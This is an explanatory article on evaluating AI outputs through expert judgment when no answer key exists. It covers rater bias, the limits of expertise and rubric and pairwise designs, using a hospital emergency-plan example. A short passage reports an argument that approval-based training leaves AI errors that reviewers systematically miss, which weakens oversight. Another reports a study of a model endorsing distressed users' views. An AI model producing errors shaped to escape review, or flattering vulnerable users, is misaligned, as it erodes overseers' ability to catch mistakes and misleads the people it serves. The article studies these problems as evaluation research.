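# Evaluating AI outputs by expert judgment when there is no ground truth

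## What it means to evaluate without ground truth

Ground truth is an accepted correct answer, or an observed outcome, against which someone can score a piece of work. Arithmetic exercises and yesterday's weather forecast both have one. Much of what people now ask AI systems to write has no ground truth, including emergency plans, scenarios, policy analyses, research ideas, and philosophical arguments. To evaluate such a text, evaluators usually ask people who know the subject to judge it, or use a second AI model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, as a cheaper substitute. Because these judgments take the place of an answer key, their quality limits the quality of the evaluation.

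Suppose a hospital's managers ask an AI system for plans to keep the hospital running through a power cut of a week or more. They get six plans, which they label A to F. Three experts each score every plan from 1 to 10 for feasibility: an engineer who looks after hospital power systems, an intensive-care physician and an emergency planner. The engineer gives Plan A a 7.

A 7 on a test of ten sums means seven right answers, but the engineer's 7 could mean several things. She may think the plan has a 70 percent chance of keeping the wards open, or that it beats most plans she has read. She may have found three faults and taken off a point for each. The managers can't look up anything that would show 7 to be right and 5 to be wrong.

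People who study measurement call each plan an *item*, each person or model that scores it a *rater*, and the three experts together a *panel*. The *construct* is the quality the scores should measure, which here is feasibility.

### Late truth, unobserved truth and no single truth

Sometimes the truth becomes known only after a decision has to be made. Say the AI system also forecasts a 20 percent chance that the region will lose power for more than three days within the next five years. Anyone can check in five years whether it happened, but the hospital has to decide about generators now, so it can only judge the forecast by its reasoning. Even the outcome will be weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, since a 20 percent chance comes up one time in five. But from a record of hundreds of forecasts and their outcomes, evaluators can learn which forecasters and which judges of forecasts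 to trust.

The six plans are harder to evaluate, because the hospital will adopt one of them at most and the long power cut may never come. If it does come, the staff will learn how the chosen plan went and very little about the other five. There is presumably a fact about how each of those would have worked, but nobody will ever observe it. Scenarios are hard to evaluate for a similar reason. Each describes one of many possible courses of events, and a scenario that does not come true may still have been a good one to prepare for. Drills provide some of the missing evidence, since they can test the generator and the phone list, but they cannot show whether nurses will still turn up on the fifth day of a power cut, when their own homes have also been without power.

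Other questions have no single right answer that anyone could observe, even later, such as whether a hospital short of fuel should keep its dialysis unit or its operating theatres open. Experts who agree on every fact about the fuel and the patients may still disagree because they weigh the patients' claims differently. The average of a three-person panel's answers reflects what those three people value, so another panel could reach a different average without making a mistake.

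A single plan will often contain questions of all these sorts, plus some with definite answers, such as how many hours the generator runs on a full tank. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual questions than whole documents, and the type of question affects what an evaluator should do when raters disagree. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how researchers use human raters, recommends keeping disagreement as part of the result when the question is subjective or depends on culture. When the criterion is objective and safety is at stake, as with a drug that a patient must not take, the review treats substantial disagreement as a warning that should trigger stricter checks. If the engineer and the physician differ about the generator's running time, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator should find out who before averaging their answers.

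### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A task is crisp when someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. Working out what a research paper implies is fuzzy. Saying what a photograph shows is also fuzzy, though less obviously, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a shape a bus.

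Fuzziness alone is no great obstacle to evaluation, since people recognise buses without difficulty. Evaluation becomes difficult on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. A panel of eminent physicists in 1880 would very likely have endorsed it, with high agreement. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

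Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, contains many fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot observe what they most want to know. They can try to raise a model's benchmark score by training it, running the benchmark and trying again, but they cannot give a very capable model the opportunity to do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how far the results apply to the system they are worried about. They also have to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Because the studies share methods and assumptions, ten of them may provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much less.

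Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on correcting their mistakes through continued testing, as physicists did with the aether, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The argument is strongest for catastrophic failures. People notice and fix smaller failures in deployed models, which gives alignment researchers some feedback. Whether lessons from small failures hold for large ones is also a fuzzy question.

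### Fast progress on checkable work

AI systems have improved fastest on tasks where a machine can check the answer. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Automatic checking makes those rewards easy to produce. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found accelerating progress on three measures, drawn mostly from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

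In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at both verifiable tasks and tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of task models can complete, based on the time a person needs for the task. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. In one of the judgment tasks METR had added, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR staff scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above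 the bar" at designing evaluations, after rating models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR reached this result by expert judgment because no answer key exists for a useful evaluation. Its staff applied their own standard, and "useful to METR" is narrower than "good". Faisal adds that there were few judgment tasks and that the human completion times were mostly estimates. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that models lagged on this kind of work in late 2026 than for any estimate of how quickly they are catching up. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

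METR's Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026 rated AI agents well below human experts in judgment and reliability but exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites that report and presents results that suggest a similar pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 percent of the index's 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, which specialists wrote and checked. In another part of the index, called LMCA, models rate arguments against philosophical and strategic positions, and their ratings are compared with those of experts. The best models scored well below the highest LMCA score that the researchers think possible. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two parts differ in more than how easily answers can be checked.

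Cooper and colleagues also give a reason for urgency. They write that once models can do expert-level work on AI risk, AI output in the field might dwarf what people produce unaided. Experts' time to read it will not grow at the same rate.

### What a rating contains

Here are the scores that the three experts gave the six hospital plans.

| Plan | Engineer | Physician | Planner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
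| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| F | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| **Average** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

A simple model treats every number in the table as a sum of four parts:

rating = item quality + rater severity + the rater's own reaction to this item + chance

Severity is a rater's general tendency to score low or high. The engineer's average is 5 and the average of all the scores is 6, so her severity is −1. The planner's is +1 and the physician's is 0. Plan C's average is 8, so from severity alone one would expect the engineer to give it 7, but she gave it 6. She may have taken off the extra point because of something specific to Plan C, such as its reliance on fuel deliveries by roads that could be closed. In that case she would mark it down again next month. Or she may have scored it lower because she read it last, when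 she was tired, and next month she would give it a 7. With only one score per expert per plan, the managers can't separate her reaction to the plan from chance. They would have to ask her to rate Plan C again after she had forgotten her first answer.

The model also helps interpret a score of 7. All three experts gave Plan A a 7, but that was the highest score the engineer gave any plan, while the planner gave it to four of the six. In the model, the engineer's score is 7 − 1 + 1 and the planner's is 7 + 1 − 1. The engineer liked Plan A more than her usual standard would predict, and the planner liked it less. Each difference offset that expert's usual strictness or leniency, so both gave the same score.

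Nobody observes item quality, the first part of the sum, directly. The managers estimate it from the average in the last column. With enough raters, the differences in severity, the personal reactions and the chance errors tend to even out, but averaging does not remove an error that all the raters share. If every expert overrates Plan C for the same reason, the average rises just as it would if the plan were better.

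### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the extent to which the ratings would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. Researchers express it as coefficients computed from tables like the one above. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting the ratings as measures of the construct.

People can agree on a measurement and still be wrong. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 4 kilograms too heavy, and a man who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it. Three members of his family read the dial, and all three say 74. The next morning they get 74 again. A fourth reader would not reveal the error, but a 10-kilogram gym weight would, because the dial would show 14. The hospital has no plan of known feasibility that it could give its experts as a similar check.

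The scale's error is the same for everyone, so it still shows which member of the family is heaviest. A panel whose members were all equally strict would likewise rank the plans correctly. Errors that vary from item to item are worse because they can change the ranking. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of raters who consistently prefer longer answers even when length has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose Plan C is by far the longest of the six, and each expert has given it two extra points without noticing. Without those points, Plan C would average 6 and Plan A would rank first. The scores in the table already include the extra points, so neither they nor any coefficient of agreement would reveal the error.

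Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude. The same review points out that users' satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seemed to them but not of whether it was accurate. The hospital's scores might be a fair guide to which plan an experienced reader finds convincing but a poor guide to which one would keep the ventilators on.

Hard-to-supervise tasks are those on which raters share an error, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make this problem worse. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Over time, more of the remaining errors are ones the whole panel misses. Bowkis and colleagues base this prediction on how training works, and they concede that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch.

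The scoring of LMCA, the collection of rated arguments, has the same limit. A model that reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly would score 100, but those ratings contain noise, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with the best possible judgment would score only about 85. They based this estimate on how closely the experts agreed with one another, so it accounts for differences between the experts but not for mistakes they share. If all the experts misjudged an argument in the same way, a model that judged it correctly would lose points.

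## Deciding whether experts can judge the task

Members of a panel can share a mistake because their work never gave them the chance to correct it. Before the hospital's managers collect any scores, they should ask whether experience in power engineering, intensive care or emergency planning helps anyone tell which plan would work. People with decades of experience in a field usually feel that they can tell. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether such people are right in professions where the outcomes eventually became known, and the results vary widely by task.

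### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The predictions were about outcomes such as students' academic performance or whether patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

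Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the clinicians, though they were still often wrong. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

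Inconsistency explains part of the gap. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then built a formula that applied the same weights to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no knowledge that the clinician lacked, so it did better because it applied the weights consistently. The clinicians did know something useful, but chance variation in their judgments hid part of it.

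Evaluators of AI-written plans can rarely replace a panel with a formula. To build a formula that predicts outcomes, they would need many similar cases and a reliable measure of how each turned out, and the hospital has six plans and no outcomes. The clinical studies are useful to the managers mainly as a warning about trusting confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He felt just as sure about new candidates even after figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

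### Political forecasters

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting long-range forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. The experts were highly educated and experienced, but their long-term forecasts of political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because large historical developments depend on too many accidents for anyone to foresee. They ask the reader to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

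Forecasters did better over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments in which most questions resolved within about a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team that scored thousands of volunteers. Each year it grouped roughly the top 2 percent together as "superforecasters", regardless of their credentials. They kept their lead in later years, so luck cannot explain most of it, although working together probably helped them.

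A track record is a good way to find judges when questions resolve quickly and in large numbers. It is much less useful for choosing someone to judge a ten-year scenario, because nobody has been scored on enough of them to have a record. Skill at one-year questions may carry over to longer ones, but Tetlock's earlier results are a reason to doubt that it carries over very far.

### What experience can teach

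By the early 1990s, studies of clinical psychologists had mostly found poor judgment, while studies of physicists and chess masters had found remarkable skill. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the difference came largely from the tasks. For example, he found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

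According to Shanteau's list, experts do well when the thing they judge does not change while they judge it, when it is an object rather than somebody's behaviour, and when similar problems recur. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts, analyse it objectively and find out afterwards whether they were right. Shanteau drew up the list by comparing professions whose results he already knew. The list is a sensible guide for a new task, but it should not be treated as a law.

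Kahneman and Klein reduced the matter to two conditions. They had started from opposite sides: Kahneman had made his name by documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree and mostly failed to. Both concluded that people develop trustworthy intuition only if:

1. the environment is regular enough that some observable signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and
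2. people can learn those signs, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell which infants were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

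A task can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players learn real skill even though they lose many hands, because good bets pay off more often than bad ones. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to get typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

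The two conditions produce quite different advice for four kinds of AI output.

| AI output | Is the environment regular? | Do experts get quick, clear feedback? | What their judgment is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for review | Yes, the same code usually behaves in the same way | Within minutes for ordinary bugs; late or never for rare security holes | Finding bugs; less so for predicting how easy the code will be to maintain |
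| Reply to a patient's question | Fairly, for doses and warning signs | Often in the clinic; seldom on what a patient did after reading a written reply | Medical accuracy and missed dangers; less so for how the patient will react |
| Ten-year scenario | Hardly | Once, ten years late | Contradictions and factual errors; hardly at all for how likely the scenario is |
| Hospital plan | In part | Often for generators and drills; almost never for week-long power cuts | Single components; less so for whether the whole plan would work |

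All three experts scored the feasibility of the whole plan, but each has learned from experience about only part of it. The engineer has probably started backup generators hundreds of times and seen which ones fail, the physician has watched patients deteriorate when equipment stopped, and the planner has run drills and found out who answered the phone. It's possible that none of them has ever kept a hospital open for a week without mains power.

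Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and consider it normal. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they do some of their tasks well and others badly. An auditor who is reliable on unpaid invoices may be much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. People are poor at noticing when they have moved from a task they do well to one they do badly. The planner may be as sure about the fifth day of the power cut as he is about the phone list, so the managers should not treat his confidence as evidence that his 7 is right.

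### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas provide the most direct test of expert judgment on AI output, because someone can carry them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Some wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Others reviewed those ideas mixed with ideas from an LLM, without knowing which were which. The reviewers scored the AI ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility was not statistically significant according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field.

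At the time, this was striking evidence that a model could propose ideas at an expert's level. But Si and his colleagues cautioned that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and they proposed having researchers carry out the ideas to see whether the ratings matched the results.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

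| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The researchers who tried out the ideas received them at random within their chosen topics, so the fall can't be explained by selecting only the best-rated ideas. That selection would probably have caused some fall, because the highest scores usually contain some luck.

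After the experiments, the human ideas were ahead on every score, but with 43 projects that lead could be chance. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, they found significant differences on every score except novelty. But several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general, so comparing by project is safer. The AI ideas had clearly lost their lead, but the data do not establish that the human ideas were better.

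Si and colleagues first checked whether the researchers' changes to the ideas were the cause. They found about three changes per idea in both groups, all to details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

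The reviewers' comments show that, before the experiments, many had assumed the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and said it would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method had worked. They also began to notice missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

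The earlier scores also did little to distinguish good ideas from bad within each group. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With so few ideas, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The first ratings were also noisy. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) randomly split each idea's ratings from the 2024 data into two sets and compared their averages. After adjusting for the small number of ratings, it found a correlation of about 0.42 between the two sets. That much noise weakens any correlation, but it would not normally eliminate a strong one.

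All the ideas concerned prompting, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now several generations old, so the numbers are out of date as a measure of what models can do. The reviewers' difficulty is more likely to have lasted, because reviewers still have to imagine how a proposal's experiments will turn out.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Scoring ideas one at a time may put experts at a disadvantage. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks, a narrower question with a known answer. They took the pairs and the results from published papers. They recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The majority in each group of five chose the better idea 48.9 percent of the time, about what chance would give.

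With 45 pairs, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 35 to 63 percent, so the experts may have had a little skill. Wen and colleagues also picked the best person in each topic, based on scores on the same pairs, and these people averaged 60 percent. But if five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the best of them will get about 69 percent on average. The 60 percent is therefore no evidence that some of these experts were good at the task. Finding that out would have required testing the same people on new pairs, much as the forecasting tournaments followed people from one year to the next.

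Language models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better at first, scoring near chance even when they could search for papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and their results. With paper search, the trained model chose correctly on 64.4 percent of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585. Like Meehl's formulas, it learned from thousands of cases with known outcomes. A researcher sees a small fraction of that number in a career and almost never learns how the ideas she turned down would have worked.

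This comparison was hard on the experts in some ways, since they spent about nine minutes on each pair and judged 45 pairs from a part of the test set that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging. The contrast between the trained and untrained models is better evidence because it rests on many more pairs, and it suggests that feedback was what was missing.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs with known benchmark results to train much smaller models. *rTaste* (2026) had six leading models propose small experiments, forecast whether each would succeed and rank them. A separate agent then tried to run them all. Although the models had read papers and searched for related work before proposing anything, their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a judge that had read only the original paper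 and the proposals. The study provides little evidence about experts because it had no human baseline and all its labels came from models, including some of those being tested.

Results differ when experts and models can learn as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight AI research problems to 24 experts and 20 models. Each proposed an experiment, saw the result after a coding agent had run it, then chose the next one. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert attempt to reach the same score, though the margin is uncertain (2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Their result shows that a model can now beat experts at directing research of this kind, but judging a written proposal before anyone has run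 an experiment is a different skill.

Experts can also agree and still predict no better than chance. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 experts in website design which of two versions of a page had won a real test on customers. They agreed moderately, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but they picked the real winners no better than chance. Dooskin estimates that the 15 answers carried about as much information as two independent ones. His company sells automated predictions of this kind and gains if human experts look bad, so someone else needs to repeat the result. Still, he offers a plausible explanation, which is that people in the trade have learned the same rules about what customers like, and many of those rules are wrong.

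### Who counts as an expert

Most of these studies chose their experts by publications, employers or training, which are signs of acceptance by others in the field. Kahneman and Klein note that recognition by colleagues identifies experts well where colleagues can see results. For example, firefighters can say that a fire would have spread less under another captain because they have watched both captains at work. Where nobody sees results, colleagues can still recognise who is well read and argues well, but they may mistake that for good judgment.

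*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but develops only under conditions that can be specified. Someone with a long career has had time to learn, but the managers still need to find out what that person could have learned from the work. An engineer who has spent five years repairing generators in regions with frequent power cuts may be a better judge of the fuel plan than a professor of electrical engineering, but a worse judge of a new battery design.

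For some questions, the right raters are the people who will use the output rather than experts. Nurses who would have to follow a plan are the best people to ask whether they can understand it, and patients know best whether a reply felt kind. These ratings become unreliable when evaluators use them to measure something that users cannot judge well.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from distressed people, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. Both versions were more soothing than the model's ordinary replies. The friend version more often endorsed the writer's view of events, such as by agreeing that somebody else was to blame, while the therapist version more often offered another way of looking at things. Ordinary adults still rated the two versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to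 4.

Chi and colleagues then asked the same adults directly whether the replies contained endorsement. Both of the study's clinically trained raters had found it in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of those, or 60 percent. The lay raters did recognise other features, such as replies written in a therapist's style.

The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement on it was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 on soothing. The 30 instances are those on which both agreed, so they were probably among the easier ones, and the lay raters might have missed more of the subtle cases. The two experts may also have learned the same convention about what counts as endorsement. The study supports using trained raters to detect this behaviour and users to say how helpful a reply feels. Nobody followed the writers to find out whether endorsement harmed them, so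 the study cannot establish which replies were better for the people who received them.

### Judging the parts

A defender of expert panels can accept all these results and still reply that experts are good at judging parts of a problem. The engineer can see that the generator will run out of fuel on the third day without foreseeing the whole week. Shanteau's list supports this, since it includes breaking a problem into parts among the things that help experts perform well.

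In the ideation studies, one AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist, and the researcher who carried out the project had to remove it. A reviewer could have caught this in the proposal by looking the dataset up. Reviewers could also have caught at least some of the missing comparisons and high costs in the proposals, but they noticed them only later. They had overlooked these faults while deciding how exciting the idea was. A reviewer whose only job was to check the datasets and comparisons would probably have found more of them.

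Kahneman and Klein recommend the *premortem*, a method that directs experts' attention in this way. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed badly, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People can generate more criticisms when they take the failure as certain. The hospital's panel could do this for each of the six plans before scoring any of them. This would produce a list of possible faults, many of which someone could check.

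A plan can still fail when experts have correctly approved its parts. Suppose the engineer is right to approve the fuel deliveries and the physician is right to approve the staffing, but the deliveries and the staffing depend on the same bridge. If the bridge floods, the plan fails. Experts may also check the parts they know best and leave out the one that matters most. Judging the parts therefore supports a narrower conclusion. It is useful for the managers to know that the engineer found no fault in the fuel calculation, but they cannot turn that into a probability that the wards will stay open.

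### A short test for choosing raters

The managers can go through these questions for each thing they want someone to judge, before they invite anyone.

1. **What exactly will this person judge?** "Will the fuel last for seven days?" is a question for the engineer. "Is Plan C feasible?" is several questions, and no single person may be able to answer all of them.
2. **Do similar cases usually turn out in similar ways?** If they do not, as with a ten-year scenario, ask for errors and contradictions and leave out the question of how likely it is.
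3. **How often has this person found out whether such a judgment was right, and how soon?** Ask for examples. A planner who has run forty drills and two real evacuations has learned more about evacuations than one who has written forty plans.
4. **Can anyone check the person's accuracy?** Past forecasts are best. If there are none, a few questions with known answers or a plan with planted flaws will provide some evidence.
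5. **Does the answer depend on what people experience or want?** If so, include the people concerned. Let nurses judge whether the instructions are clear, and let patients and their families have a say in whose treatment comes first.

If the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no and question 4 turns up nothing, the managers can still collect ratings. They should report them as informed readers' opinions of the plans and not use them to predict which plan would work.

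## Choosing what the experts rate and on what scale

When the managers asked for a feasibility score from 1 to 10, they made several choices without discussing them. They had the experts rate whole plans, give each plan a single number, and judge it on its own instead of against the other five. Changing any of these choices would have produced different information.

### The whole plan or its parts

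The engineer gave Plan C a 6. If she had rated the fuel supply, the wiring and the repair arrangements separately, the managers would know which part worried her and could ask for a better version. Rating parts separately also lets each expert judge mostly what she knows about.

Averaging the scores for the parts of a plan can hide a critical failure. Suppose the experts score ten parts of every plan from 0 to 10. One plan gets 9 for everything except the oxygen supply, where it gets 0, and another gets 8 throughout. The plan without oxygen averages 8.1 and ranks higher. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, separates critical failures, which make a piece of work essentially unusable, from major ones, which seriously damage it. The managers could make the same distinction and reject any plan with a critical failure before averaging the scores. They also need at least one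 question about the whole plan, because some faults, such as two services depending on the same bridge, don't belong to any single part.

### One score or several

A *holistic* rating is one overall score, and an *analytic* rating is a set of scores on separate criteria. According to the summary in *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (2024), research on language examinations generally favours holistic scoring because examiners work faster, need less training and tend to agree more. Analytic scores provide more detail, but some of it may be illusory because of the *halo effect*, where an examiner who liked a student's vocabulary may give the grammar a similar mark.

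Analytic scoring does better in research on school and university marking. Jönsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and found that rubrics can make marking more reliable if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training. A later experiment by Jönsson and colleagues found that teachers of English and mathematics agreed slightly more when they graded analytically. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) describes both studies.

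Studies of LLM judges also conflict. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles with a tree of yes/no questions about health advice, and its automated evaluator's chance-corrected agreement with six clinical experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. But the new rubric probably differed from the old one in more than its format. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), splitting a holistic rubric helped a little on one set of essays. On another task, it cut the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's from 0.54 to 0.17. The study attributes the drop to the complexity of the criteria and the way the parts were combined. Splitting a question seems to help when each part is easier to answer than the original and the parts are combined much as people weigh them.

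It can be hard to tell whether different criteria measure different things. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare research ideas from 24 AI systems on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. The systems' scores on these criteria all correlated above 0.95. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that one general reasoning ability lies behind all five, but the halo effect would produce the same pattern. A seeded item, one with a planted flaw, could help distinguish the two explanations. If researchers mark down an original idea with an impossible experiment on novelty as well as feasibility, they are not judging the two criteria separately.

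Separate criteria are still worth using when experts know about different things, as at the hospital. They also show where a panel's judgment is weak. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, the clinically trained raters agreed much less on endorsement than on soothing, and a single quality score would have hidden the difference.

### Scoring alone or comparing

The planner gave Plans A, B, E and F a 7. If the managers asked him which of A and B he would rather use, he would have to look for a difference. Comparisons also remove differences in severity, because the engineer's tendency to score low and the planner's tendency to score high don't affect which of two plans each prefers. They may still disagree, as they do about A and C.

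In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn choices between pairs of items into a scale. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. People will therefore prefer each of two nearly equal items about equally often, but will choose a far better item almost every time. The proportion of wins measures the distance between the two items on the scale.

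The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, is a convenient form of this idea. It gives every item a positive number, its strength *p*, and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Suppose twelve emergency planners compare some of the hospital's plans. Nine prefer A to E, and eight prefer C to A. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the managers can set E's strength at 1. A's strength is then 3, because A beat E three times out of four and 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. C's strength is 6, because C beat A two times out of three and 6 / (6 + 3) = 0.67. The model then predicts that C would beat E with probability 6 / (6 + 1), or 86 percent, although nobody has compared them.

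If the planners did compare C and E, and only six of the twelve preferred C, no set of strengths would fit all three results exactly. A computer would find the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. The poor fit might be due to chance, or it might mean that the planners judge some pairs by fuel and others by staffing, so one scale cannot describe their preferences.

Chen and colleagues used this model to rank their 24 systems and reported the results as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294, and DeepSeek V3.2, without any added agent software, came seventh with 1,099. The 195-point gap implies that researchers would prefer GPT-5.1's idea to DeepSeek V3.2's about three times out of four.

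The researchers who made pairwise comparisons in Ideation Arena did not agree much. When two of them judged the same pair for overall quality, they agreed 56.8 percent of the time, counting ties as half a vote for each side, and guessing would produce about 50 percent. Chen and colleagues also report a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with such a low rate. Comparisons nonetheless have a reputation for producing more agreement than absolute scores, and *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) repeats this claim.

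The ranking of systems was nevertheless stable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly recalculated it with half of the researchers left out, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 on average. Each system had taken part in more than 400 comparisons, so much of the noise averaged out. The hospital is ranking six individual plans. If each of its three experts judges all 15 possible pairs, each plan will take part in only 15 comparisons, so the managers should expect a much less certain ranking.

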